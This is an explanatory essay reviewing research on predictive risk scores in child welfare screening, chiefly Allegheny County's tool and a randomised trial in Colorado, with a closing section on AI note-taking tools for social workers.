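Two workers can read the same referral and reach different decisions. Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025), in *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, gave 49 Norwegian child welfare workers the same ten fictional cases and asked them to rate the care each child was receiving, from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). Their agreement was 0.50 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and for some cases the spread of ratings was hard to distinguish from random numbers. About a quarter of the variation arose because some workers were stricter than others across all ten cases. The rest was less predictable, since the same worker could be stricter than colleagues on one case and more lenient on the next, so retraining the strict workers would not solve the problem.

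Studies in other countries have also found that practitioners disagree about the same case. Nordmo and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which 62% of the practitioners who read a case recommended keeping the family together and 38% recommended separating it. In *Decision making in child protection* (2020), 828 practitioners in Israel, the Netherlands, Northern Ireland and Spain judged a written case, and their judgements varied with their own attitudes to child welfare and with the country they worked in.

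These experiments may overstate how inconsistent real decisions are, because the participants worked alone from a short text, whereas a real screener can ring the school back or ask a colleague. But Nordmo and colleagues also cite research in which Norwegian counties differed substantially in how serious a referral had to be before they investigated it.

Workers also have too little time to read all the available records. American agencies decide what to do about four million reports of maltreatment a year, and workers have only minutes for each one, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). In Allegheny County, call workers have access to hundreds of data elements about the children and adults in a referral, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). One worker may check the father's criminal record and the next may not, whereas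 a model uses the same fields every time.

Grimon and Mills also calculate, from Californian investigations between 2014 and 2019, that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody had investigated. This explains why agencies want help deciding which reports to investigate, though it does not show that a score would have picked out these children.

Research on prediction goes back to Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist who published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, Meehl reviewed twenty forecasting studies on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical methods consistently beat skilled people. Many clinical psychologists were hostile to the idea.

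Later research mostly supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that statistical rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians in only 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience did not change the pattern. They did relatively worse when they had interview material, which is a concern for social work because its main method is talking to families. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) reached much the same conclusion from 136 studies, but Grove led both reviews, so they are not independent.

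Consistency is part of the explanation. A formula gives each fact the same weight every time, which a tired person may not do. Human judgement can also be inaccurate. A StateScoop article on American risk models includes the heading "The gut isn't good at this," and Nordmo and colleagues summarise a series of British studies in which child welfare workers' forecasts of what would happen to families were, on average, close to chance. The workers tended to overestimate how likely bad outcomes were.

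The argument has gaps, however. The reviews cover health and behaviour in general, and *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, a medical paper, warns that such broad findings are hard to apply to clinical practice. It also mentions newer research in which simple rules of thumb sometimes beat statistical models. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, object that such comparisons typically assume the recorded outcome is exactly what the decision-maker cares about. Many child welfare models predict removal from home, but a child can be in danger and need help without needing to leave the family.

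Meehl also compared formulas with experts, but agencies buy formulas for experts to use. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) note that, in earlier research, people who had such a tool often made no better decisions than people without one.

### Objective in the sense of impersonal

"Objective" can mean true, or it can mean impersonal, so that the answer does not depend on who works it out. The historian of science Theodore Porter studies only the second meaning in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), which restates the argument of his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*.

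Risk scores are objective in the sense that they don't depend on the screener's opinion of the family. Two screeners who run the same referral through Allegheny's model get the same number. That number may still be a poor guide to the danger the child is in, and it depends on choices people made earlier. For example, in the version that De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied, the screen showed the highest score of any child on the referral, so a family with four children had more chances of a high score than a family with one.

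Porter calls this reliance on fixed rules in place of personal judgement "mechanical objectivity". He argues that officials and professions adopt it when others do not trust them. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs, but the congressional committees that oversaw it seldom looked closely at the figures because their members wanted projects for their own districts.

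Then electricity companies and railways, which saw public dams and canals as unfair competition, began to challenge the calculations. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, also fought the Corps over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. After more than a decade of open conflict, the government moved towards uniform methods. The agencies lost some freedom in planning, but they became harder to accuse of playing politics.

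American accountants went through something similar. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures alone could mislead investors and that the public should rely on professional judgement. Regulators wanted standard categories and largely got them. Porter takes this as a sign of the profession's weakness, because a powerful profession can use its discretion in matters of public interest.

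Child welfare agencies are in this kind of weak position. Much of the public distrusts them, the people they investigate have reason to fear them, and reporters and courts examine their mistakes in detail. Porter's account implies that their leaders would probably want numbers. It explains why numbers appeal to officials, but it doesn't show whether a given number is accurate.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue more broadly in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt practices that society regards as modern and rational, whether or not the practices work, because doing so brings them support and shields them from criticism. They write of such techniques, "Their use displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence." Economic analyses, for example, can help justify a company's plans "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". If the plans fail, managers can show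 that they followed a prudent procedure.

Meyer and Rowan expect this behaviour most where outsiders find results hard to judge. Child protection fits that description well, because outsiders cannot see the injuries that an agency's good decisions prevent.

### Blame, courts and funders

An inquiry into a child's death works backwards from the death through the file, so missed signs look obvious. Directors can lose their jobs over such deaths. In 2008, after the death of Peter Connelly, a toddler in the London borough of Haringey, the government minister Ed Balls removed Sharon Shoesmith, the borough's director of children's services. The Court of Appeal later ruled that she had been treated unfairly. A director who has to explain why a worker closed a case can defend the decision more easily with a low score from a tested model than with a colleague's impression of a phone call.

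Nordmo and colleagues point out that a missed case of abuse damages the profession's reputation, while the harm of an unnecessary intervention falls mainly on the family, especially if the family belongs to a marginalised group. A model could in principle spare families from investigations or find children whom workers would miss, but a director worried about scandal has more reason to advertise its ability to find children. The closing line of the think tank FREOPP's summary also emphasises detection: "a system cannot protect what it cannot see".

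A score gives an agency much less protection when the agency has acted against it. If a screener closes a call that has the highest possible score and the child later dies, the agency holds a dated record of the warning. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people in three American public agencies, including six agency leaders. Some worried that a tool meant for frontline workers could be used in court as evidence for or against the agency. They also had little contact with legal experts when building or adopting the tools.

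Allegheny had a rule that reduced this danger. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a call if the model's score for removal was 18 or more out of 20. The rule was a sensible check on a high-risk decision. It also meant that if a case went wrong, a supervisor had agreed to the decision, which would help the county in court.

The grants that Saxena and Guha describe push in the same direction, because they favour "evidence-based" programmes.

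An agency can want both protection from blame and better decisions, and buying a model is consistent with either motive. How the agency treats the model afterwards is better evidence of its motives. An agency that only wanted protection would have little reason to look for faults in its model and even less to publicise them. After Allegheny County's tool went live, a technical fault turned out to have caused wrong scores in some cases. The county was open about the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) praise it for a transparency they consider uncommon. This is fairly good evidence that Allegheny wanted more from its model than protection from blame.

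Evidence for the protective motive is mostly indirect. Kawakami and colleagues' interviews show that people who shape these decisions think about the courts, but directors are unlikely to say in public that they bought a model to protect themselves. Meyer and Rowan's theory is also much older than these tools, and they developed it from organisations such as schools, hospitals and companies.

### Four uses of "evidence-based"

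When an agency or supplier calls a tool evidence-based, it may be making any of three claims:

- *Built from data.* The weights come from past records. Every predictive risk model meets this standard, including a bad one.
- *Shown to predict.* Somebody has tested the model on cases that the developer did not use to build it, and families with high scores did go on to have the predicted outcome more often.
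- *Shown to improve results.* Children did better where workers had the tool than they would have done without it. This normally takes a comparison group. Grimon and Mills, for instance, randomly assigned 4,681 cases and found 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries where workers could see a score.

Official language often combines claims about how a model is built with claims about its effects on children. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), for example, tells states that risk models help them provide "consistent and data-driven services that improve outcomes". Its brief does cite randomised trials, but a trial of one model in one county is only weak evidence for a different model in another, where the records, staff and available services may all differ. FREOPP reports that Allegheny's tool "has been associated with" a 23% reduction in child deaths and near-deaths, but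 this association cannot by itself separate the effect of the tool from other changes in the county.

To social workers, "evidence-based" means combining the best available research with the practitioner's judgement and the wishes of the person concerned, an idea their profession took from medicine. English law requires part of this. Before a council decides what services to provide for a child in need, it must find out the child's wishes and feelings as far as is practicable. By this standard, a model's score can be one part of a decision, but if a worker follows the score without asking the family what they want, the decision is not evidence-based, however well the model predicts. A director and a social worker may therefore both support evidence-based work and still disagree about whether to buy a model.

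Predicting harm is different from preventing it. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 referrals, and in 100 of them the child later suffers serious harm. A tool flags 200 of the referrals as high risk.

| | Serious harm later | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool finds 60 of the 100 children who come to serious harm, three times as many as the agency would expect to find by picking 200 referrals at random. Serious harm follows in 30% of the flagged cases and 5% of the others, so the supplier can truthfully say the tool has been shown to predict harm. But 140 of the 200 flags are false alarms, and the tool misses the other 40 children. It is right about 820 of the 1,000 referrals, or 82%. A tool that never flagged anybody would be useless but right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy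 is a poor guide when harm is rare.

The table does not show whether investigating the flagged families does any good. Suppose an investigation prevents harm in half the cases where it would otherwise occur. Investigating all 200 flagged families would then protect 30 children, but it would also put 140 families through an investigation when no harm was coming. If investigations prevent nothing, all 200 families would go through one and no child would be protected, even though the tool's predictions would be just as accurate.

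The benefit also depends on how many children workers would have found without the tool. If they would have found 50 of the 100 children by choosing 200 referrals themselves, the tool helps them find ten more, and at the same rate of success, five of those ten avoid serious harm. An agency needs this last number to judge the tool's benefit, but testing the model's predictions doesn't measure it.

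The families at highest risk are also not always the ones an investigation would help most. Grimon and Mills distinguish a child's level of risk from the difference another investigation would make. A family with ten years of reports and several services already involved may have a very high score but gain little from another visit, while a family with a short record and a violent new partner in the house may gain a great deal.

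Real agencies never have such a complete table, because they learn much more about the families they visit than about the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) add that a social worker's visit may reduce the risk. If a flagged child stays safe because somebody visited, that child appears in the table as a false alarm.

### Is consistency worth having for its own sake?

Agencies can reply that consistency is valuable even if predictions get no better. People are entitled to expect a public body to treat similar cases alike, so a family's chance of being investigated should not depend on which worker is on shift. Nordmo and colleagues argue that random variation between workers always adds error, and that it is easier to measure than bias because a researcher can see that workers disagree without knowing who is right.

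Average squared error is the square of the bias (how far judgements are off on average) plus the variance (how widely they scatter). If the right rating for a home is 5 on the Norwegian scale and two workers rate it 3 and 7, they are right on average, but each is off by 2, so their average squared error is 4. A rule that always gives 6 has a squared error of only 1, so the agency would do better to use it. But a rule that always gives 8 has a squared error of 9, more than twice the workers' error, even though it is perfectly consistent.

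The value of consistency depends on how biased the rule being applied is. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) warn that experts may agree only because they share the same mistaken beliefs or prejudices. A model that learns from past decisions can repeat these errors. If earlier workers removed poor children more readily than better-off children in similar danger, a model that predicts removal will tend to treat signs of poverty as signs of danger. The records may also cover some families more fully than others. A parent who gets drug treatment through a public programme may appear in the agency's data, while one who pays a private clinic does not.

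De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) describe a well-documented case in American health care, in which developers used patients' past costs to measure their need for care. Black patients often had considerably lower costs than white patients who were equally ill, so a model that predicted costs could consistently put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

Treating like cases alike also requires some agreement about which cases are alike. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, showed pairs of child welfare cases to 12 American parents and social workers and asked whether an algorithm should treat the two cases the same. In most scenarios, participants agreed very little. The study is too small to measure public opinion, but it suggests that developers who decide which facts count are settling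 a question on which reasonable people disagree.

The objection applies to people as well, since workers also have prejudices. If the agency allows it, researchers can run a rule on thousands of past cases and see whom it scores highly, which they cannot do with a worker's intuition. But a biased rule is more dangerous in one respect, because it affects every case in the county rather than only one worker's cases.

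Agencies can reduce inconsistency without a model. If two workers rate a referral separately and the agency averages their ratings, the variance falls by half, provided their errors are independent. Any prejudice they share remains, as it would in a model. But this takes two people's time for every referral, while a model's score takes almost none, so a short-staffed agency is likely to prefer the model.

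## Do risk scores make child protection decisions better?

Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have consulted a computer-generated risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before deciding whether the county should investigate a family. Researchers have studied this tool more closely than any other in child protection. Their work gives good reason to think that the score contains useful information and that screeners who see it choose somewhat different families to investigate. It is less clear whether children in Allegheny are safer as a result, because the county changed several other rules at the same time. The best evidence on safety comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, where hospital admissions for injuries fell even though workers did not simply follow the score.

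### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of abuse. Most reports instead allege neglect or some other risk of harm, and the county can choose whether to investigate them. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, analysed almost 80,000 of these discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the county investigated 44% of them. Before the tool was introduced, screeners could already look up a family's records, but the county gave them little guidance on how to use the information and could not check whether they had looked. Screeners also never found out what happened to the families afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

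According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the developers built the first version of the tool from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, using about 800 items of data. The records cover everyone named in a report, including parents, other children in the home and alleged perpetrators, and come from sources such as earlier referrals, the courts, the jail and birth records. The model does not use race as a predictor. For each child, it estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. The software converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score of any child in the household.

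Some scores trigger a default decision. If the score is 18 or more and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the software defaults to "investigate". If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software defaults to "do not investigate". The screener can recommend the opposite, and the supervisor makes the final decision. Closing a high-risk call requires the supervisor's explicit approval, but investigating a low-risk one does not. The caseworker who visits the family never sees the score, so it cannot directly influence their conclusions.

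Staff often override the scores. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that, over the tool's first two full years, the county investigated only 61% of the referrals the software had marked for automatic investigation. It also investigated 31% of low-risk referrals.

Allegheny County replaced the original model in November 2018 and updated it again in January 2019, and it has changed the ages and scores that trigger the defaults. Much of the published research therefore describes a version no longer in use. The county's web page still presented the tool as part of call screening in late 2026.

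### Accuracy

Risk scores predict later events moderately well. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Grimon and Mills report 0.72 for Allegheny's model, citing a 2019 county document, and 0.76 for the similar model they tested in Colorado.

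Predictive models can also do better than questionnaires. In 2018 a team that included two of Allegheny's developers compared a model for California with the state's structured assessment questionnaire. Among the 7% of children each method rated highest, about 75% of the model's group entered foster care, compared with 50% of the questionnaire's group.

Removal from home is partly the agency's own decision, however, so a model could be predicting the agency's habits rather than the danger to the child. Hospital records are an independent check. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills looked at families whose scores the workers never saw. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, and this held across racial groups, sexes and income levels.

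Results in England were much less encouraging. In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, a government-funded research centre, built eight machine-learning models for each of four local authorities and tested them on past records. It had decided in advance that a useful model needed an average precision of at least 0.65. Average precision summarises, across all possible cut-offs, the share of flagged children who go on to have the predicted outcome. None of the 32 models reached the threshold. On average, they were wrong about six in ten of the children they flagged and missed about four in five of the children at risk. The centre built the models only for the test, and social workers never used them on live cases.

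The English threshold was demanding, because high precision is hard to reach when an outcome is rare. In the Colorado trial, the tool showed workers a 48% chance of removal within two years for a child with the top score of 20, and a 14% chance for a child with a score of 15. That model would very probably have missed the English threshold too, yet it seems to have helped the workers who had it. Precision matters most when a flag leads automatically to action. A score that only informs a discussion can be useful with less precision, provided that the people in the discussion know how often it is wrong.

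In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) tested whether workers in Allegheny County made better decisions when they had a risk score. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. They compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 referred afterward.

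Decisions to investigate became moderately more accurate, although some of the improvement faded over time. Decisions not to investigate became slightly less accurate, mainly for children aged four to six. The county had required a home visit before it could dismiss a report about a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four when it introduced the tool. This change probably explains the extra repeat reports, and it makes the effect of the score hard to isolate in a before-and-after comparison. The county decided against a randomised trial, mostly for practical reasons.

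A software fault gave researchers a way to separate the influence of the score from the screeners' own judgement. Early in the tool's use, database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of the real figures, so some of the scores screeners saw were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) recalculated the correct scores and studied 11,802 referrals made before and after the tool's launch, from January 2015 to December 2017.

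Screeners did not simply follow the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the others. They also seem to have chosen well, because caseworkers, who had not seen any score, opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

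Screeners were probably not ignoring the tool, because their decisions changed when it arrived. The county went on investigating about 45% of referrals, but it investigated 71% of families with a truly high removal score, up from 58%. Screeners apparently took the score into account while still reading the records and listening to the caller.

Screeners were less successful when the fault made a family look more dangerous than it was. They investigated 57% of the families whom the software had wrongly marked for automatic investigation, compared with 66% of all marked families and the usual 45%. These figures are consistent with the wrong label causing unnecessary investigations, but they do not prove it, because some of these families may have had true scores just below the cut-off.

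De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners caught the errors partly because they could still see the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Screeners who have only ever worked with a score may be less practised at noticing when it is wrong, and by 2026 Allegheny has probably hired many of them.

It remains unclear whether workers using the score are more accurate than the score alone. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and others found that the score alone was right more often, 51.0% of the time against 46.5%. The county then sent them newer data and advised them to process it differently. When they repeated the calculation, the score alone was right 48.4% of the time and the workers 50.4%. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) withdrew any conclusion about which was better in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities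 in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

Stapleton and colleagues also object to the comparison itself, because it judges screeners by how well they predict the outcomes chosen for the tool, whereas screeners are mostly trying to decide whether a child needs a visit now. They liken this to judging a player "at a game they are not actually playing".

### How call screeners judge the score

For a study published in 2022, Anna Kawakami and others observed Allegheny's call screeners at work and interviewed them. As Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised it in 2024, the screeners used the details of each allegation to build an explanation of what was happening in the family, then decided whether to rely on the score. This would explain why they could often tell that a score was too low. The score is based on administrative records, while a screener also hears, for example, that a grandmother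 has moved out or a parent has started drinking again.

The screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted, even though the county had trained them. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to see what changed. One asked a researcher to explain it. Some of their theories about how it worked were wrong.

Some screeners also felt under pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it, and thought that managers gave too little weight to their feedback. A default decision makes this more likely, because agreeing with the software takes no effort, while disagreeing means persuading a supervisor. Overrides were common, so many screeners did disagree, but the override rate does not measure how many others had doubts and accepted the default.

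An earlier study of the tool, by Alexandra Chouldechova and others, found that screeners' decisions followed their own ratings of risk and safety more closely than the score. The researchers suspected this was partly because nobody could tell screeners why a family had scored highly. The two findings are compatible, since people who don't understand a score may discount it when they feel sure about a case and defer to it when they feel exposed.

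The county believed that screeners' perceptions were often quite different from the tool's actual effects, but it accepted that screeners needed more from the tool. It planned a training module on the science behind the model, individual feedback on overrides that had improved or worsened decisions, and perhaps several scores for different outcomes instead of one. The feedback would tell screeners whether they had been right, which they had never found out before.

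### Consistency

Consistency was one of the county's main reasons for buying the tool, but there is little sign that decisions became more consistent. The 2019 evaluation examined 11 screeners who had handled many referrals both before and after the launch. After the launch, seven of them investigated a larger share of their referrals and four a smaller share, and the differences between screeners did not shrink detectably. With so few screeners, the evaluators could have detected only a large improvement.

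The county offered two explanations. At the same time, it had given screeners more independence by asking them to recommend a decision instead of mainly collecting information for a supervisor. Screeners and supervisors also often disagreed with the score, and a tool can standardise decisions only as far as people follow it.

Screeners investigated reports involving Black children more often than reports involving white children, and Rittenhouse and colleagues, using data up to 2019, did find that the size of this gap came to vary less between screeners. This is evidence of greater consistency, but only on the racial gap. The finding also needs some caution because two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped build the tool.

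Even the score is not completely consistent, because the records behind it depend partly on human judgment. A screener chooses which relatives or partners to add to a referral, and the person named as the perpetrator can change as a case develops. The county has also revised the model and the default rules, so the same family could get the high-risk notice under one version and an ordinary numerical score under the next.

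Consistency also conflicts with the ability to correct errors. The county could have made decisions much more uniform by forbidding overrides, but screeners would then have had to act on every score that the software fault distorted. The county investigated two-thirds of marked families during that period, which was an unplanned compromise between consistency and correction.

### Fairness

The evidence on race depends heavily on what a study compares. Cheng, Stapleton and others calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high risk and nobody else. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures allow a comparison with what workers actually did before and after the launch.

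| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Following the score alone would have produced a much wider gap between the groups than the workers' decisions did. This is partly because it would have led to investigations of 58% of all children, more than the workers investigated, but the ratio between the groups would also have been worse. Workers evidently softened the effect of the score, but the gap was hardly smaller than it had been without the tool. These figures are therefore better evidence for keeping human judgement than for buying a model.

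Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the score-only rule is theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to be used without people. They compared decisions before and after August 2016 and found a more favourable result. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. They estimate that the tool reduced this gap by about three percentage points and nearly halved the gap in removals from home within three months. Most of the change came from high-risk referrals, where the default applies.

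This is a better test of the tool as the county uses it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. De-Arteaga and colleagues used a shorter period of data and found that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. Stapleton and colleagues' figures also show little change. Rittenhouse and colleagues cover nearly ten years and count referrals, not individual children, which may explain some of the disagreement.

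A racial gap can also narrow without either group being investigated less. In the high-risk group, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations rose for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the extra investigations helped the children.

The county's second evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), reports that after the tool's introduction, the racial gap in removals within six months disappeared and the gap in investigations shrank by 32%. Its table marks neither result as statistically significant. The only significant reduction in the Allegheny part of the evaluation was in the rate at which the county opened cases.

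In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union approached fairness by asking which values the developers had built into the model. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, they found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and gave higher risk scores to households with disabled residents. These patterns in the scores don't show how much the tool changed screeners' decisions, but they do show who is most exposed when screeners follow it.

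Choosing what the tool should predict involved value judgments. The developers treated another report about a child as a sign of danger, so the first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. For more than two years, a family's score could rise because the model predicted more reports. The developers had made no technical mistake, but they later dropped this outcome because a high score might reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

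Using jail and court records is also a value choice because these records, like those of publicly funded drug treatment, cover some families more fully than others. Leaving race out of the predictors does not remove these differences in coverage, which may account for part of the 17.9-point gap under the score-only rule.

Cheng and colleagues also asked the parents and social workers they interviewed about three ways to define a fair model: one that ignores race or another sensitive characteristic, one that flags each group equally often, and one that is equally accurate for each group. Participants slightly preferred equal accuracy. By that standard, workers with the tool did better than the tool alone. Stapleton and colleagues report that accuracy for Black and white children differed by 5.8 points for workers with the tool and 13.6 points for the tool alone.

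People affected by the system may reject all three definitions. In another 2022 study, Stapleton and others held seven discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of non-profit agencies. Most responses were negative. Participants thought such models increased surveillance of families, and that the county could better spend the money on the families. The county replied that participants had not seen the evidence of shrinking racial gaps and that some of their complaints concerned child welfare in general. Both points are fair, but the evidence on racial gaps would not answer an objection to the surveillance itself.

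### Child outcomes

Allegheny's second evaluation compared roughly 31,000 children referred before the tool with about 20,000 referred between October 2019 and March 2021. In the later group, families with neglect-type reports were less likely to be reported again within six months, and their children were less likely to be removed from home. Among abuse reports, which the tool did not affect, re-reports rose over the same years and removals fell by less. This comparison favours the tool, but the later period includes the worst of the pandemic, when schools and doctors saw fewer children, and the evaluators attribute the changes to "the AFST and surrounding policy and practice changes" together.

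In the same evaluation, the chance that an investigated family would have a case opened for services fell by 20%. It also fell by 18.4% in the comparison group of abuse reports, so the county concluded that other policies, rather than the tool, were probably responsible.

The trial by Grimon and Mills avoids most of these problems because it randomized which families' scores workers could see. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in Larimer County, Colorado. The team that built Allegheny's tool also built Larimer's, again to predict removal from home. The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, corrects errors in earlier drafts.

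In Larimer, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They read out the report, look up the family's history and discuss the case until they agree. The tool showed the team a score from 1 to 20 for roughly half of the families. The team decided on the others as usual, without a score. Families stayed in the same group if they were reported again. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they recorded the score in their notes for at least 73% of the decisions where they could see one.

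The researchers followed the children through statewide hospital records. The 21% reduction in hospital admissions for injuries was about three fewer admissions for every 100 children whose score was available. The p-value was 0.068, so a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. An index of harm that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not.

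These are modest statistical results, and neither is conclusive alone. All six components of the index moved in the right direction, and the result held up in various checks. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. The largest effect, a 60% drop in the number of children in the worst-off 1% (p = 0.004), came from a test they had not planned in advance. Confirmed diagnoses of maltreatment were too rare to show a clear effect, and the researchers detected no change in removals or repeat reports to the agency.

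With the score, workers got better at choosing which families to visit within each level of risk. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, against 6% when it had not. Later harm among children who were not investigated was also lower when the team had seen a score, though that result was only marginally significant. Workers did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards those with high scores. Many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation, and a high score alone did not give workers legal grounds to visit.

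Notes from the meetings suggest why the scores helped. Teams with a score were more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The score summarised only the past, not the current allegation, which may have left the team more time to ask what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, reminded teams to consider the family's history. If so, a good checklist might provide some of the benefit at a lower cost.

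The score therefore had its effect through the teams' judgement. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the score, children would have done no better than under workers who had it, and the county would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own.

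A rule like Allegheny's, which makes investigation the default for the highest scores, would probably have added little in Larimer. When teams worked without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom they chose not to investigate later suffered much more harm than average. When teams could see the score, the children with a score of 20 whom they chose not to investigate suffered only slightly more harm than average, which suggests that teams using the tool were already finding most of those in danger.

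The trial is less informative about race. Only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, and some of the comparisons rest on groups of about two dozen. Black children with low scores were far less likely to face an investigation when the team could see the score, but the size of the change is very uncertain. An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between groups of children, but that result came from a software error. The latest version describes those reductions as statistically indistinguishable from zero. Allegheny's summary of its second evaluation, written before the correction, still marks the Colorado reduction in hospital disparities as significant.

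Larimer began offering the score for all families when the trial ended, and Allegheny County's 2024 review listed Larimer among the places using such a tool. Grimon and Mills put the cost at about $280,000 over the first two years, then $15,000 a year. They estimate that preventing maltreatment of 20 children would save the public about $1.25 million, mainly in special education, criminal justice and health care. Little of that money would return to the child welfare agency, so a tool that is good value for the public may still be a net cost to the agency.

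A newer trial tested a score at a later stage, when supervisors decide which families already under investigation need closer attention. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

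In Northampton, unlike in Larimer, the agency did more for the children with the highest scores. Some of the fall in later reports may be due to the extra removals, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported. Foster care can protect a child but also do lasting harm, so fewer reports alone do not show that the children were better off.

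## Do AI note-taking tools save time, and who gets it?

The evidence is good enough to conclude that AI transcription tools save time for most of the social workers who use them. It is much weaker on how much, because reported savings range from a few minutes to more than a day a week, and checking the drafts takes up some of the time saved. The evidence comes from interviews, user surveys and pilots that councils ran themselves, often with the supplier's help. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of the time these tools save in social care, although researchers have run such trials of risk scores. Who benefits depends largely on what the council wanted from the software.

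### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The fullest account is *Scribe and prejudice?*, a report the Ada Lovelace Institute published in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that specialises in care law. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools. The others were senior managers who buy or evaluate them, and experts from industry and universities.

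Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told a CELCIS webinar that some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, which could mean several hours a week. Others said the tool saved them "two or three minutes here or there". Some saved nothing because they checked every draft line by line against their memory of the conversation. Keir Starmer's claim that AI could almost halve paperwork time therefore describes the users who gained most.

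This study cannot give a reliable average time saving, and it over-represents people who had kept using the tools. It is more useful for explaining why savings vary so much. Some social workers let the software record a visit and draft the report. Others use it only for recording and write the report themselves, which saves time on note-taking but not on writing. Recordings from a hospital ward, or from a large family whose members shout over each other, tend to produce poor drafts. CASCAIDr also lists gaps in training, and local expectations about the length and detail of records, which can fill the saved time with more work.

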